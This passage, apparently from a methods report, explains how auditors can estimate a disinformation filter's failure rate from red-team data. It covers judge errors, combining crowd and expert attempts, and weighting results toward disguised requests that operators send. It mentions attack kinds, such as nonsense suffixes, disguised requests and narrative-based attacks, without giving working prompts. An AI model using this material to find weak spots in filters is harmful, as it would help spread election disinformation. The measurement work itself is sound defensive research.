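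A judge's error rates can also vary by attack. Chouldechova and colleagues point to research showing that common judges misclassify some hallucinated answers as successful attacks. Attacks that append nonsense strings to a prompt may produce more of these answers, and so appear more effective than they are. Error rates measured on one version of a model may also no longer hold after its developer changes how it refuses. Claude 2.1, for example, had a safe way of responding that two judges often misclassified as harmful.

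None of these studies measured how a judge's errors vary with language, but such variation could bias comparisons between languages. Suppose the model fails 10% of the time in both English and Spanish. The judge's FPR is 5% in both, but its TPR is 81% in English and 50% in Spanish. It flags 9.5% of the Spanish outputs, and correcting this with the English error rates gives a Spanish failure rate of 5.9%. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the filter works better in Spanish, because the judge misses more of the Spanish failures.

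When a judge's quality is uneven, its useful predictions can be wasted even if the unevenness causes no bias. Xu and Sun construct a case in which the predictions rise with the true values in one part of the data and fall with them in another. The two patterns cancel, so tuning sets λ to 0 and discards useful information. They propose using the predictions only where they are informative, with the same selection in both sets. If a judge read English well and Spanish badly, an auditor could use it for the English outputs and rely on experts for the Spanish ones.

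Auditors often try several judges or prompts before settling on one. If they choose the one that agrees best with the 400 expert labels and then use the same labels to estimate its error rates, they will underestimate those rates. Feng and colleagues recommend using separate data to choose the judge.

The standard errors above also ignore the clustering of prompts by author. If 250 people wrote 40 prompts each and the intraclass correlation of the judge's flags is 0.2, the design effect for the 10,000 outputs is 8.8. The standard error of the flagged rate then rises from 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points, which makes the large set much less useful. Even a perfect correction gives the failure rate only for the prompts in the pool. The next two sections cover experts who write their own prompts and operators who ask for different things.

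Finally, none of these methods can correct the expert labels. Feng and colleagues name human disagreement about safety as an unsolved problem for their test, which treats the expert label as the truth. Suppose that a second expert in the worked example has a stricter idea of what counts as deceptive and calls 12 of the 37 failures harmless. The expert-only estimate falls from 9.3% to 6.3%. That change is about twice the standard error, and labelling more outputs would not reduce it, because the two experts are applying different standards. Two experts should therefore label some of the same outputs independently and discuss any disagreements. Some will be mistakes, such as a polling date that one expert failed to check. If the rest come from different readings of the criterion, the auditor can rewrite it and have the outputs labelled again, or publish a failure rate for each reading.

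## Combining many crowd prompts with few expert prompts

Corrected labels show how often the prompts in one pool succeed, but crowd prompts and expert prompts are separate pools that succeed at different rates. If an auditor merges them, the combined rate depends mostly on how many prompts of each kind the budget allowed. In a hypothetical audit, 5,000 crowd prompts succeed 5% of the time and 200 expert prompts succeed 25% of the time. The combined rate is 5.8%, and hiring more crowdworkers would lower it even if the filter stayed the same.

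Engineers have a similar problem with computer simulations, where an accurate program may be too slow to run often and a fast one may be wrong. Their solution, multi-fidelity estimation, uses many runs of the fast program to improve an estimate based on a few runs of the accurate one. Nobody appears to have published work applying this method to crowd and expert red-team prompts, so its likely benefit has to be worked out from the theory and from tests on other problems.

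### From simulators to red teams

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, combined expensive runs of a complex program with cheap runs of simpler approximations, and tried this on two versions of an oil reservoir simulator. In its basic form, their model treats the expensive output for an input x as a multiple of the cheap output plus a discrepancy:

expensive(x) = b × cheap(x) + d(x)

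The discrepancy d follows a Gaussian process, which usually means that similar inputs have similar discrepancies. A few runs of the slow program therefore give information about nearby inputs for which only the fast program has run.

*Optimal Model Management for Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimation* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2016) estimates the average output over randomly drawn inputs, which is closer to a failure rate. One test estimated how far a damaged plate bends on average when its thickness, load and damage are uncertain. The accurate program took 0.41 seconds per run. The fastest approximation, a machine-learning model trained on 256 accurate runs, took about 1.5 microseconds, and its results had a correlation of 0.998 with the accurate ones. Across two engineering problems, combining the accurate program with approximations cut computing time by a factor of up to about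 10,000.

Rex and Qian (2026) point out in *Analytically Optimal Sample Allocations for Nested Multivariate Multifidelity Control Variate Estimators* that using the cheap source alone introduces bias. If the crowd succeeds on 5% of goals and experts on 25%, a million more crowd attempts would only make the 5% estimate more precise.

The two sources also need comparable inputs. Peherstorfer and colleagues say that their method can include experiments and expert opinions, provided that each source can be evaluated on any specified input. Two simulators can easily be run on the same plate, but a crowdworker and a specialist who choose different topics have no input in common. Organisers can address this by giving both groups the same goals. If the exercise is already over, the auditor can sort the prompts into cells defined by narrative, language and task, and compare the two groups' success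 rates within each cell.

Both approaches aim to estimate the expert rate. Specialists may be more skilled than most disinformation operators and may ask for different things, so the estimate still needs the adjustment for real operators described in the next section.

### Giving both groups the same goals

In a paired design, the organisers draw goals at random from the goal distribution D. Crowd members attempt all of them, one attempt per goal, and specialists attempt a random subset. The estimate of the expert rate is

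expert rate on shared goals + α × (crowd rate on all goals − crowd rate on shared goals)

If the shared goals happen to be hard, the crowd does worse on them than on the rest, and the term in brackets raises the estimate to compensate. Statisticians call a cheap, correlated measurement used this way a control variate. Prediction-powered inference has the same form, but it uses a judge's and an expert's labels of the same answer, whereas here two people write different prompts and get different answers.

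The estimate uses the crowd's results only as a difference, so they don't have to be accurate. A cheap judge can label the crowd's outputs as long as it applies the same standard to shared and unshared goals, while experts label the outputs of the expert attempts. The judge's errors weaken the correlation between the two groups' results, which makes the crowd data less useful but does not bias the estimate.

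Suppose that specialists attempt m goals and the crowd attempts M, including those m. If the expert results have variance σ² and a correlation of ρ with the crowd's, the best choice of α gives the estimate a variance of

σ² × [(1 − ρ²) / m + ρ² / M]

The first term is the variation in expert results that the crowd's results can't predict, and only more expert attempts reduce it. More crowd attempts reduce the second term. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when

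M / m = √[(cost ratio) × ρ² / (1 − ρ²)]

where the cost ratio is the price of an expert attempt divided by the price of a crowd attempt.

In a hypothetical audit, an expert attempt costs $60, a crowd attempt costs $0.60, and the budget is $12,000, which would buy 200 expert attempts with no crowd attempts. If the correlation is 0.7, the best ratio is 9.8 crowd attempts per expert attempt, so the auditor buys 182 expert attempts and 1,800 crowd attempts. The experts succeed on 20% of the shared goals, and the crowd succeeds on 14% of the shared goals and 16% of all goals. The best α is about 0.81, so the estimate is 20% + 0.81 × (16% − 14%) = 21.6%.

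The variance is 39% lower than with 200 expert attempts, which reduces the standard error from 2.8 to 2.2 percentage points. An auditor who used only experts would need about 325 attempts, costing $19,500, for the same precision. The gain depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation | Crowd attempts per expert attempt | Variance reduction at equal budget | Limit with unlimited free crowd data |
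|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 0% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 16% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 9.8 | 39% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 20.6 | 72% | 81% |

At these prices, the money is better spent on experts when the correlation is below about 0.2. The last column (ρ²) applies when a large crowd collection already exists and experts can attempt a random subset of its goals.

No published study seems to have measured the correlation between crowd and expert results on the same goals. For a rough comparison, *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) used automatic preferences as a control variate for human preferences between two models' answers. This reduced the number of human labels needed by up to 12.2% with an off-the-shelf evaluator and up to 24.8% with one trained on earlier human labels. The reduction equals ρ², where ρ is the correlation between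 human and automatic preferences, so the correlations were at most about 0.35 and 0.50. The human and the evaluator had read the same answers, so two red-teamers who write their own prompts may well agree less.

A control variate can also make the estimate worse. The auditor has to estimate α from the shared goals, and if the crowd succeeds on 5% of 182 goals, the estimate of α depends on about nine successes. Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to help train a robot. In *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning*, they warn that a badly estimated coefficient can make the combined estimate noisier than one from the high-fidelity data alone. Their method monitors for this and sets the coefficient to zero when the evidence doesn't support using the simulator. An auditor can do the same, preferably using a rule written down before the results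 arrive.

Another problem is that the standard allocation breaks down when the expensive source costs a lot relative to the budget, according to *A Multifidelity Monte Carlo Method for Realistic Computational Budgets* (2022). With $300 and a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives 4.8 expert attempts and 15.2 crowd attempts. Rounding both down gives a variance 17% higher than buying only five expert attempts. Rex and Qian also warn about rounding and propose a search over whole numbers.

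An audit could easily have only five specialists, though they would usually make more than five attempts between them. The crowd data can compensate for an unlucky draw of goals but not for an unlucky choice of specialists. If one of the five is unusually good at getting around filters, the expert rate will be high on every goal that person attempts, and nobody could detect this from the crowd's results. The organisers should therefore assign each specialist goals at random from the list, and hire more specialists before asking each for more prompts.

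### Adding a third group

An auditor may also have prompts from trained volunteers or from software. Peherstorfer and colleagues show that a source's value depends on the others in use, so a source that correlates well with the experts is not always worth including. Suppose volunteers cost $6 per attempt and have a correlation of 0.6 with the experts, while the crowd still costs $0.60 and has a correlation of 0.5. At equal budget, experts and crowd together reduce the variance by 16%. Experts and volunteers reduce it by only 2%, because the volunteers are expensive for what they add. Using all three groups reduces it by 9%, so the auditor should leave the volunteers out, even though their results are closer to the experts' than the crowd's are.

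Peherstorfer and colleagues deal with this by calculating the variance for every permitted combination of sources and choosing the combination with the lowest, which is quick when there are fewer than ten sources. In their analysis, a source that captures something the others miss can be more useful than an accurate source that repeats them, so prompts from speakers of a neglected language may help more than prompts from a second English-speaking crowd.

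### The ceiling on yes/no results

The correlations in the table may be impossible to reach when each attempt is scored only as a success or a failure. If experts succeed far more often than the crowd, there will be many goals where an expert succeeds and the crowd fails, even if both groups find the same goals difficult.

Let the crowd succeed on a share p of goals and the experts on a larger share q. The correlation is highest when experts succeed on every goal where the crowd does. Both groups then succeed on a share p, the covariance is p − pq, and dividing by the two standard deviations gives

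highest ρ = √[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))]

With p = 5% and q = 25%, the correlation cannot exceed 0.40. At the invented prices, adding crowd prompts would reduce the variance by at most about 8%, and unlimited free crowd data would reduce it by at most 16%. The reduction would be smaller with real groups, because the crowd will sometimes succeed where an expert fails.

*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a real example of attackers with different success rates on the same tasks. However, it tested faithfulness, not disinformation, and all the attackers were language models. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of eight attackers succeeded 2.5% of the time and the strongest 10.3%. At these rates, the correlation between their results could not have exceeded 0.47. Against Llama 3.1 70B, their rates were 1.7% and 13.0%, and the correlation could not have exceeded 0.34. The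 strongest attacker, Phi-3.5-mini, was one of the smaller models, so auditors should check that an expensive source is better before treating it as the reference.

Replacing the crowd's yes/no result with a score could raise the correlation. A judge could rate how close each answer came to usable disinformation, from 0 to 10. The scores would distinguish goals on which the crowd nearly succeeded from goals on which it made no progress, and an expert is more likely to succeed on the near misses. Scoring adds little cost, but evaluators would have to test on the shared goals whether the score predicts expert success.

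Averaging several crowd attempts at the same goal also helps, but it costs more. Suppose that 20% of goals are easy, with success rates of 21% for the crowd and 85% for experts, and the rest are hard, with rates of 1% and 10%. The overall rates are again 5% and 25%. The correlation between crowd and expert results is 0.25 with one crowd attempt per goal and 0.60 with the average of 20, because the average shows much more reliably which goals are easy. If an existing collection already contains 20 attempts per goal for very many goals, using them can reduce the variance by up to 36%, compared with 6% for single attempts. But if the auditor has to buy the attempts at $0.60 each, or $12 per goal, the best combination of both groups has a variance 14% higher than experts alone.

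Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect in their robot experiments. The correlation between the simulator and the real robot arm was about 0.17 when they compared individual steps, partly because events such as grasping an object happened at different moments, and about 0.6 when they added up the steps of each episode. A crowd member and an expert may likewise succeed on different goals within a narrative that both groups find easy overall. Comparing success rates for whole narratives would reveal this agreement but leave fewer data points for estimating the relationship.

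### Linking cells instead of goals

Most existing crowd data did not come from a paired design. If the crowd chose its own subjects, an auditor can still sort both groups' prompts into cells, such as "false polling hours, in English, as a social media post", and model the relationship between the rates:

log-odds(expert rate) = a + b × log-odds(crowd rate) + d

The log-odds of a rate p are log(p / (1 − p)). The offset a measures how much better experts do in general. A slope b below 1 means their advantage is smaller in cells where the crowd already does well. The discrepancy d varies by cell and covers whatever the other two terms miss. This is the linear relationship from Kennedy and O'Hagan applied to log-odds. Using log-odds keeps the predicted rate between 0% and 100%, whereas a rule that multiplied crowd rates by 2.8 would turn a crowd rate of 40% into an expert rate of 112%.

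In an invented audit, specialists have tested three English cells with 50 prompts each:

| Cell | Crowd rate | Expert rate | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented eligibility rules | 2% | 6% | 1.14 |
| False polling hours | 5% | 14% | 1.13 |
| Rumours of violence | 10% | 26% | 1.15 |

The slope is almost exactly 1 and the offset is about 1.14, so the experts' odds of success are 3.1 times the crowd's. No expert has tested false polling hours in Spanish, where the crowd succeeds 4% of the time. The crowd's odds there are 4/96, or 0.042. Multiplying by 3.1 gives 0.13, which corresponds to an expert success rate of 11.5%.

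That prediction assumes the offset is the same in Spanish. If the experts have no advantage there, the offset is 0 and their rate is 4%, the same as the crowd's. If they know local phrasings the filter misses, the offset might be 2.3 and their rate 29%. The crowd data can't distinguish these cases, because the crowd rate is 4% in all of them.

Differences of this size are plausible. In *Anecdoctoring*, Cuevas and colleagues compared attacks based on single claims with attacks based on whole narratives and a knowledge graph. Calculated from their reported success rates, the log-odds advantage of the narrative attacks was 1.4 on GPT-4o, 2.3 on GPT-4o-mini, 1.0 on Llama 3.1 70B and −0.4 on Llama 3.1 8B. Software wrote both kinds of attack, so these are not offsets between a crowd and experts, but they suggest that an auditor should re-estimate the offset for each model and be cautious about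 applying it to a new version of the filter. A later section describes a related link that OpenAI has fitted from hard test prompts to rates in production.

The offset is also uncertain because the expert samples are small. The three expert rates above come from 3, 7 and 13 successes. Even if every cell had the same offset and the crowd rates were exact, the offset's 95% range would be about 0.7 to 1.6, and the predicted Spanish rate could be anywhere from 8% to 17%. Real counts this small would normally scatter much more than the invented ones used here. Crowd rates based on few prompts add another error, because their noise tends to make the fitted slope too flat.

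### Pooling and checking the cells

Once specialists have tested a few Spanish prompts, the auditor has two estimates for that cell: the experts' own success rate and the prediction from the other cells. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two on the log-odds scale. The weight on the cell's own data is

τ² / (τ² + s²)

where s is the standard error of the cell's own log-odds, and τ is the standard deviation of the discrepancies between cells. A cell with plenty of expert data mostly keeps its own estimate, and one with little data stays close to the prediction.

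Suppose specialists try 20 Spanish prompts and six succeed, a rate of 30% compared with the predicted 11.5%. If τ is 0.6, the cell's own data get 60% of the weight and the pooled estimate is 21%. With 60 successes in 200 prompts, the estimate would be 28%. A τ of only 0.2 would mean the auditor had good reason to think the cells behave alike, and the estimate after 20 prompts would be 13%.

τ therefore matters a great deal, and three cells are far too few to estimate it. When τ is 0.6, about 95% of cells have offsets between 0 and 2.3, so an auditor should expect a rate between roughly 4% and 29% for the Spanish cell before any expert tests it. Auditors usually fit a hierarchical model, which estimates τ together with the offset and slope and includes the uncertainty in all three in its predictions. The model can also use the counts directly, which avoids the infinite log-odds of a cell with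 no successes.

This favours spreading the expert prompts widely. With J cells, N expert prompts in total and a slope fixed at 1, the variance of the average offset is approximately

τ² / J + v / N

where v is about 8 when experts succeed 14% of the time. For 150 prompts and a τ of 0.6, the standard error is 0.42 with three cells and 0.28 with 15. The 15-cell design gives a less precise rate for each cell but a better link for predicting the untested ones.

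Before relying on the link, the auditor can test it by leaving out one cell at a time, fitting the link to the others and predicting the missing expert rate. In the invented audit, this predicts 5.8%, 14.2% and 25.4% for cells where the experts found 6%, 14% and 26%. Predictions from real data would miss by more, and some of the error would come from sampling noise in the held-out cell. An observed rate of 14% from 50 prompts has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, so a single miss of five points would not count against the link.

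Le Gratiet (2012), in *Recursive co-kriging model for Design of Computer experiments*, derived a fast way to run this kind of check on Kennedy and O'Hagan's model and showed that a simpler step-by-step version of the model gives identical predictions. The speed matters for large simulations, but an audit with a few dozen cells is small enough that the model can be refitted from scratch each time.

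The left-out cells should resemble the gap that the auditor needs to fill. Predicting one English cell from two others gives little evidence about predictions for Spanish. If specialists have tested several languages, the auditor should leave out all the cells in one language at once, and do the same for narratives and tasks. An audit with expert data in only one language can't test whether its link holds in another.

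### Choosing the next expert audit

The same calculations can show where further expert attempts would help most. If the overall failure rate is a weighted average of the cell rates, each cell contributes its squared weight times the variance of its estimate. The auditor can work out how much 20 more expert prompts would reduce that contribution. In this invented example, the contributions are in squared percentage points:

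| Cell | Weight | Expert prompts so far | Estimated rate | Contribution now | After 20 more prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| B | 30% | 20 | 20% | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 11.5%, from the link | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The next 20 prompts should go to B, where they would reduce the standard error of the overall rate from 3.3 to 2.7 percentage points. Cell A matters more to the overall rate but already has good data. Experts have never tested cell C, but even a large error there would hardly change the overall rate. The weights may be guesses, though, and an auditor who never tests cells like C will not find out whether the link works for them. Reserving some expert prompts for untested cells would be sensible.

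In practice, the auditor doesn't know the variances at the start. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, address this problem where several automatic judges with different prices score model answers. Their method first has every judge score every answer a few times to estimate the variances. It then adds a safety margin, so that a judge isn't treated as perfectly reliable just because its first few scores agree, and uses the adjusted estimates to divide the remaining budget. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) studies how to allocate the budget with a single judge.

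The optimal plan in Lee and colleagues sends each answer to the judge with the lowest cost multiplied by variance. For crowd and expert prompts, that product is $0.60 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about $0.03, for the crowd and $60 × 0.25 × 0.75, or $11.25, for the experts. Under this rule, the whole budget would go to the crowd, and the result would be a precise estimate of 5% when the expert rate is 25%. The rule fails here because the method assumes that every judge is right on average, which Lee and colleagues describe as an idealisation that may hold approximately after calibration.

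Methods that use a biased source need a limit on the bias. In *Beyond Static Bias*, Lu, Hong and colleagues (2026) study how to find the best of several options when a cheap source is biased but the bias has a known bound. An auditor could look for the cell with the highest failure rate in the same way. Suppose experts succeed 26% of the time in one cell, and the crowd succeeds 4% of the time in another, with a margin of error of one percentage point. If the expert rate can exceed the crowd rate by at most ten points, the second cell's expert rate is no higher than 15%, so the auditor can rule that cell out without an expert test. If the bound is 25 points, the second cell's expert rate could be as high as 30%, so it needs an expert test.

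Lu and colleagues also allow the cheap source to improve with use, as an automatic judge might when its developers retrain it on new labels. Once the cheap source's sampling error is small, their algorithm takes more cheap measurements only if they should reduce the bias bound enough to be worthwhile. For any one option, these extra measurements can cost at most as much as one expensive measurement, or 100 crowd attempts at the invented prices. They tested the algorithm on simulated data and on a task with a language model as judge. To use it for red-teaming, an auditor would have to know in advance how fast the crowd's bias shrinks, which nobody has measured.

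A paired design can also give a biased estimate if the crowd improves during the exercise. Suppose the organisers share successful tricks each week and the experts' goals all come from the first week. The crowd will succeed less often on the shared goals than on the rest because it had not yet learned the tricks, but the correction will raise the estimated expert rate as if the shared goals happened to be harder. The organisers can prevent this by spreading the shared goals at random over the whole exercise.

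Choosing audits based on earlier results can also cause bias. Suppose that experts test ten prompts in a cell and test ten more only if none of the first ten succeeds. If the true rate is 10%, the average estimate under this rule is 11.7%, because the experts collect more data after a zero but keep any higher result as it is. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by deciding which tasks to repeat before they see any outcomes.

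In their main example, Cheng and colleagues have a budget of 1,100 outputs for 880 coding tasks. They run every task once and a random 220 of them a second time. The method measures how often two runs of the same task disagree and uses this to calculate the confidence interval. Compared with uniform random sampling, it narrowed the average interval for 15 of the 16 model configurations, and the median reduction was 30.6%. They note that if the evaluator chose the repeats after seeing earlier outcomes, the interval's guarantee would need a separate proof.

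An auditor can get some of the benefit of both approaches by splitting the expert attempts. Half could go to goals drawn at random before the exercise begins, and half to whichever cells look most informative as results come in. The random half gives an unbiased estimate of the expert rate and a fair test of the link, while the targeted half improves the link where it is weakest. If the estimates from the two halves differ by more than their standard errors can explain, the auditor should report the one from the random half and look for the cells where the link fails.

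## Reweighting results to the requests adversaries send

The methods in the previous section estimate how often experts succeed on the goals the organisers chose. Disinformation operators send a different mix of requests, with more ordinary-looking writing jobs and fewer open demands for propaganda. If the filter handles the two kinds differently, the estimate will be wrong for operators. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls the missing property distributional validity, meaning that the test inputs represent those the system will receive in deployment. An auditor can partly restore it by giving more weight to results from the kinds of prompt that operators send more often. Survey statisticians have long made corrections like this, but nobody appears to have published one for disinformation prompts.

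### Why more data does not help

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error of a sample that nobody drew at random. If the sample contains a fraction f of the population, then

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population, and ρ is the correlation between an item's outcome and whether it is in the sample. To derive the formula, let R be 1 for items in the sample and 0 for the rest, and let Y be the outcome. The sample average is the population mean of R × Y divided by f, so the error is the covariance of R and Y divided by f. That covariance equals ρ × σ × √(f(1 − f)), and dividing by f gives the formula.

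Random sampling keeps ρ very close to zero, but other ways of collecting data usually don't. In an invented example, operators send 100,000 requests and investigators recover 10,000 of them. The filter fails on 36.5% of all the requests but only 30% of the recovered ones, because clumsy operators are easier to catch and the filter blocks more of their requests. The correlation ρ is only −0.045, but the 10,000 recovered requests estimate the overall failure rate about as accurately as 55 randomly sampled requests would.

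Meng used a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election to estimate that the correlation ρ between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it to a pollster was about −0.005. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be only as accurate as those from a random sample of about 400. The usual formula would give a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points, but the real one is about 5. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves". The sample alone can't be used to estimate ρ, because it contains no information about the items left out.

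The formula applies to samples that are part of the population, such as the recovered requests. Crowd prompts are not operators' requests, so an auditor can't calculate ρ for them, but collecting more of them fails to help for the same reason.

In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) tested Meng's argument on three surveys of COVID-19 vaccination, using official counts of first doses as the benchmark. A survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week and overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points in May 2021. Its April estimate was about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per wave was 14 points too high in May. The Axios–Ipsos poll had only about 1,000 responses per wave, but it recruited people by post from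 a list of addresses and gave internet access to those who lacked it. It was 4.2 points off in May, and its confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

Weighting did not correct the errors in the large surveys. The Census Bureau adjusted for race and education, but its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave using only the age and gender adjustments from the Facebook survey. The result was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey in the same period, so most of the difference came from who took part. An auditor's estimate could likewise stay wrong after weighting crowd prompts by language and topic if the filter is responding to something nobody recorded.

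Later studies found similar errors. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that a survey in India with a median of 25,000 responses had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for one with 2,700. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates and found a median error of 9.8 percentage points. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) examined a poll on the 2024 US election and found errors of more than ten standard deviations for Trump's vote in the states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas.

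The operators of the Facebook survey accepted that it overestimated vaccination but defended it as useful. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) explain that they designed it to follow trends and compare places, which a biased survey can do if its bias stays roughly constant. They calculated that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did on 27 March 2021, and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer. A crowd exercise might likewise show which of two filters is better even if both estimated failure rates are wrong. However, Bradley and colleagues found that the Facebook survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising, so its bias was not constant.

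Reinhart and Tibshirani also object that the formula assumes every recorded answer is correct. If people misreport whether they were vaccinated, the error shows up in ρ as though it came from sampling. A judge's mistakes would have the same effect on red-team data, so the auditor should correct the labels before adjusting for the mix of requests.

### Weighting by type of request

Suppose that the auditor sorts requests into types. Type t makes up a share cₜ of crowd prompts and oₜ of operators' requests, and the filter fails on a share rₜ of it. The failure rate for operators is the sum of oₜ × rₜ over all types, which can also be written as

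operators' failure rate = sum of cₜ × (oₜ / cₜ) × rₜ

The ratio oₜ / cₜ is the importance weight, which is how much more common the type is among operators than in the crowd. The auditor multiplies each crowd result by the weight of its type and averages over all the crowd prompts. In this invented example, overt requests ask openly for disinformation and disguised ones hide the purpose:

| Type | Share of crowd prompts | Share of operators' requests | Weight | Failure rate |
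|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 80% | 10% | 0.125 | 5% |
| Disguised | 20% | 90% | 4.5 | 40% |

The filter's failure rate on the crowd's prompts is 0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 40% = 12%. On the operators' mix, it is 0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 40% = 36.5%, about three times as high. With 1,000 crowd prompts, the unweighted estimate of 12% has a 95% margin of error of 2 percentage points. With 100,000 prompts, the margin would be 0.2 points, but the estimate would still be 24.5 points too low.

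Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the result now depends mostly on the 200 disguised prompts. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For 1,000 prompts, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (800 × 0.125² + 200 × 4.5²), or about 246. The weighted estimate has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for 1,000 prompts in the operators' proportions. Another 10,000 overt prompts would leave it at 3.1, so the organisers would do better to ask the crowd for disguised requests.

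Meng shows that uneven weights increase the error unless they also reduce ρ enough to compensate. In the example, the weights clearly reduce ρ enough, provided that two conditions hold.

One condition is that the crowd data must include every type of request that operators use. A type with very few prompts is almost as bad as a missing one. If a type makes up 20% of operators' requests and the crowd tried it only twice, changing one of those two results moves the overall estimate by ten percentage points. Merging the type with a similar one would make the estimate more stable, but it assumes that the filter fails equally often on both.

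The other condition is that failure rates are equal within each type. For example, a disguised prompt from the crowd must be as likely to succeed as a disguised request from an operator. This is more plausible when types are narrow, such as "disguised requests for a news article in Spanish" rather than "disguised requests", but narrower types contain fewer prompts each, and more of them are empty. Weighting can't correct for a difference in skill between two people who send the same type of request.

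The auditor also needs to know the type of every prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that measurement problems in red-team studies are often impossible to fix afterwards unless someone logged the experiment in great detail. Whoever assigns the types should not know which prompts succeeded. Suppose that labellers who know the results reclassify 20 successful overt prompts as disguised because they assume the prompts must have been subtler than they looked. This relabelling alone raises the estimate from 36.5% to 41.2%.

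### Finding out what operators send

Setting the weights requires estimating each type's share of operators' requests, and every available source has problems. As explained earlier, threat reports are better evidence that a type exists than of how common it is.

Provider logs are the best source for anyone who can get them. A provider could randomly sample requests from the accounts it has banned for influence operations, have specialists sort the requests by type, and publish each type's share without publishing the requests. But the shares would describe only the operators the provider caught, who may be more overt than the rest.

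Specialists can also estimate the shares from experience. Suppose three of them separately put the disguised share at 60%, 85% and 95%. With the failure rates in the example, the operators' failure rate would be 26%, 35% or 38%. The auditor should report all three, because an average would hide the disagreement. The specialists may still all be wrong in the same direction if they have read the same threat reports.

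With two types, the effect of an error in the shares is easy to calculate. If d is the disguised share, the operators' failure rate is

5% + 35% × d

An error of ten percentage points in the share therefore moves the estimate by 3.5 points. If the filter failed equally often on both types, the shares would not affect the estimate. An auditor should spend most effort on estimating the shares of types whose failure rates differ most.

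A small sample of logged requests can be enough to estimate the share that are disguised. If 90 of 100 randomly chosen requests are disguised, the standard error of the share is 3 percentage points, and the standard error of the failure rate is 3.3 points, compared with 3.1 if the share were known exactly. But if the 100 requests came from five operators who wrote 20 each, with an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the share would be 9.7 points. That would add more uncertainty to the failure rate than the 1,000 crowd prompts do.

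The shares must also match the denominator of the failure rate. If one automated operation sends 90% of all malicious requests, it gets 90% of the weight in a rate per request but counts only once in a rate per operator.

### Joining the crowd data to a small reference sample

When prompts differ in many overlapping characteristics, such as language, task, narrative and tone, an auditor can't calculate weights by counting prompts in a table. The auditor can instead train a statistical model on the crowd data to predict whether a request will succeed, then average its predictions over a small reference sample of operators' requests. The auditor can also train a statistical model to tell crowd prompts from operators' requests and turn its output into weights, though either model may be wrong.

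A doubly robust estimate combines them, and is correct in large samples if either one is right:

average prediction for the reference sample + average over crowd prompts of weight × (result − prediction)

In the example, suppose the prediction program correctly gives overt requests a 5% chance of success but gives disguised ones 30% instead of 40%. Its predictions average 27.5% over the operators' mix. The crowd's disguised prompts succeed ten percentage points more often than predicted, so with the correct weights the second term adds 0.2 × 4.5 × 10 = 9 points, for a total of 36.5%.

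Now suppose that the weights are wrong as well, and treat operators as sending 60% disguised requests instead of 90%:

| | Correct weights | Wrong weights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| Wrong predictions | 36.5% | 33.5% |

Even with both programs wrong, the estimate is off by only 3 percentage points. The wrong predictions alone would give 27.5%, and the wrong weights alone would give 26%. The 3-point error is the product of the two mistakes (10 percentage points × 0.3), so it is small whenever both are modest.

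Chen, Li and Wu (2018) developed a doubly robust method for surveys in *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*. It combines a convenience sample containing the answers of interest with a probability sample that supplies background information about the population. The method was more robust and efficient than existing methods in simulations, and they applied it to a Pew Research Center survey.

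Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, adapted the approach to ratings of AI outputs. Their method could estimate how safe a chatbot's answers seem to a particular group of users when the available ratings come from a general crowd. They ask a language model to rate each output as a person with specified characteristics would, and use this rating as one of the inputs to the prediction program. Prediction-powered inference, described earlier, assumes that the labelled and unlabelled sets come from the same population. In tests on wholly or partly simulated data, its confidence intervals often missed the true value when the two populations differed, while the doubly robust intervals stayed reliable under larger differences.

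Guerdan and colleagues' method also handles missing ratings, by dividing each weight by the probability that the rater completes the rating. Suppose that experts can label 90% of overt outputs but only 60% of disguised ones, because the rest contain claims they can't check. The weight of each labelled disguised output then rises from 4.5 to 4.5 / 0.6 = 7.5. This correction works only if the skipped outputs are no more likely to be failures than the labelled ones of the same type, which is doubtful if the hardest claims to check are also the most convincing.

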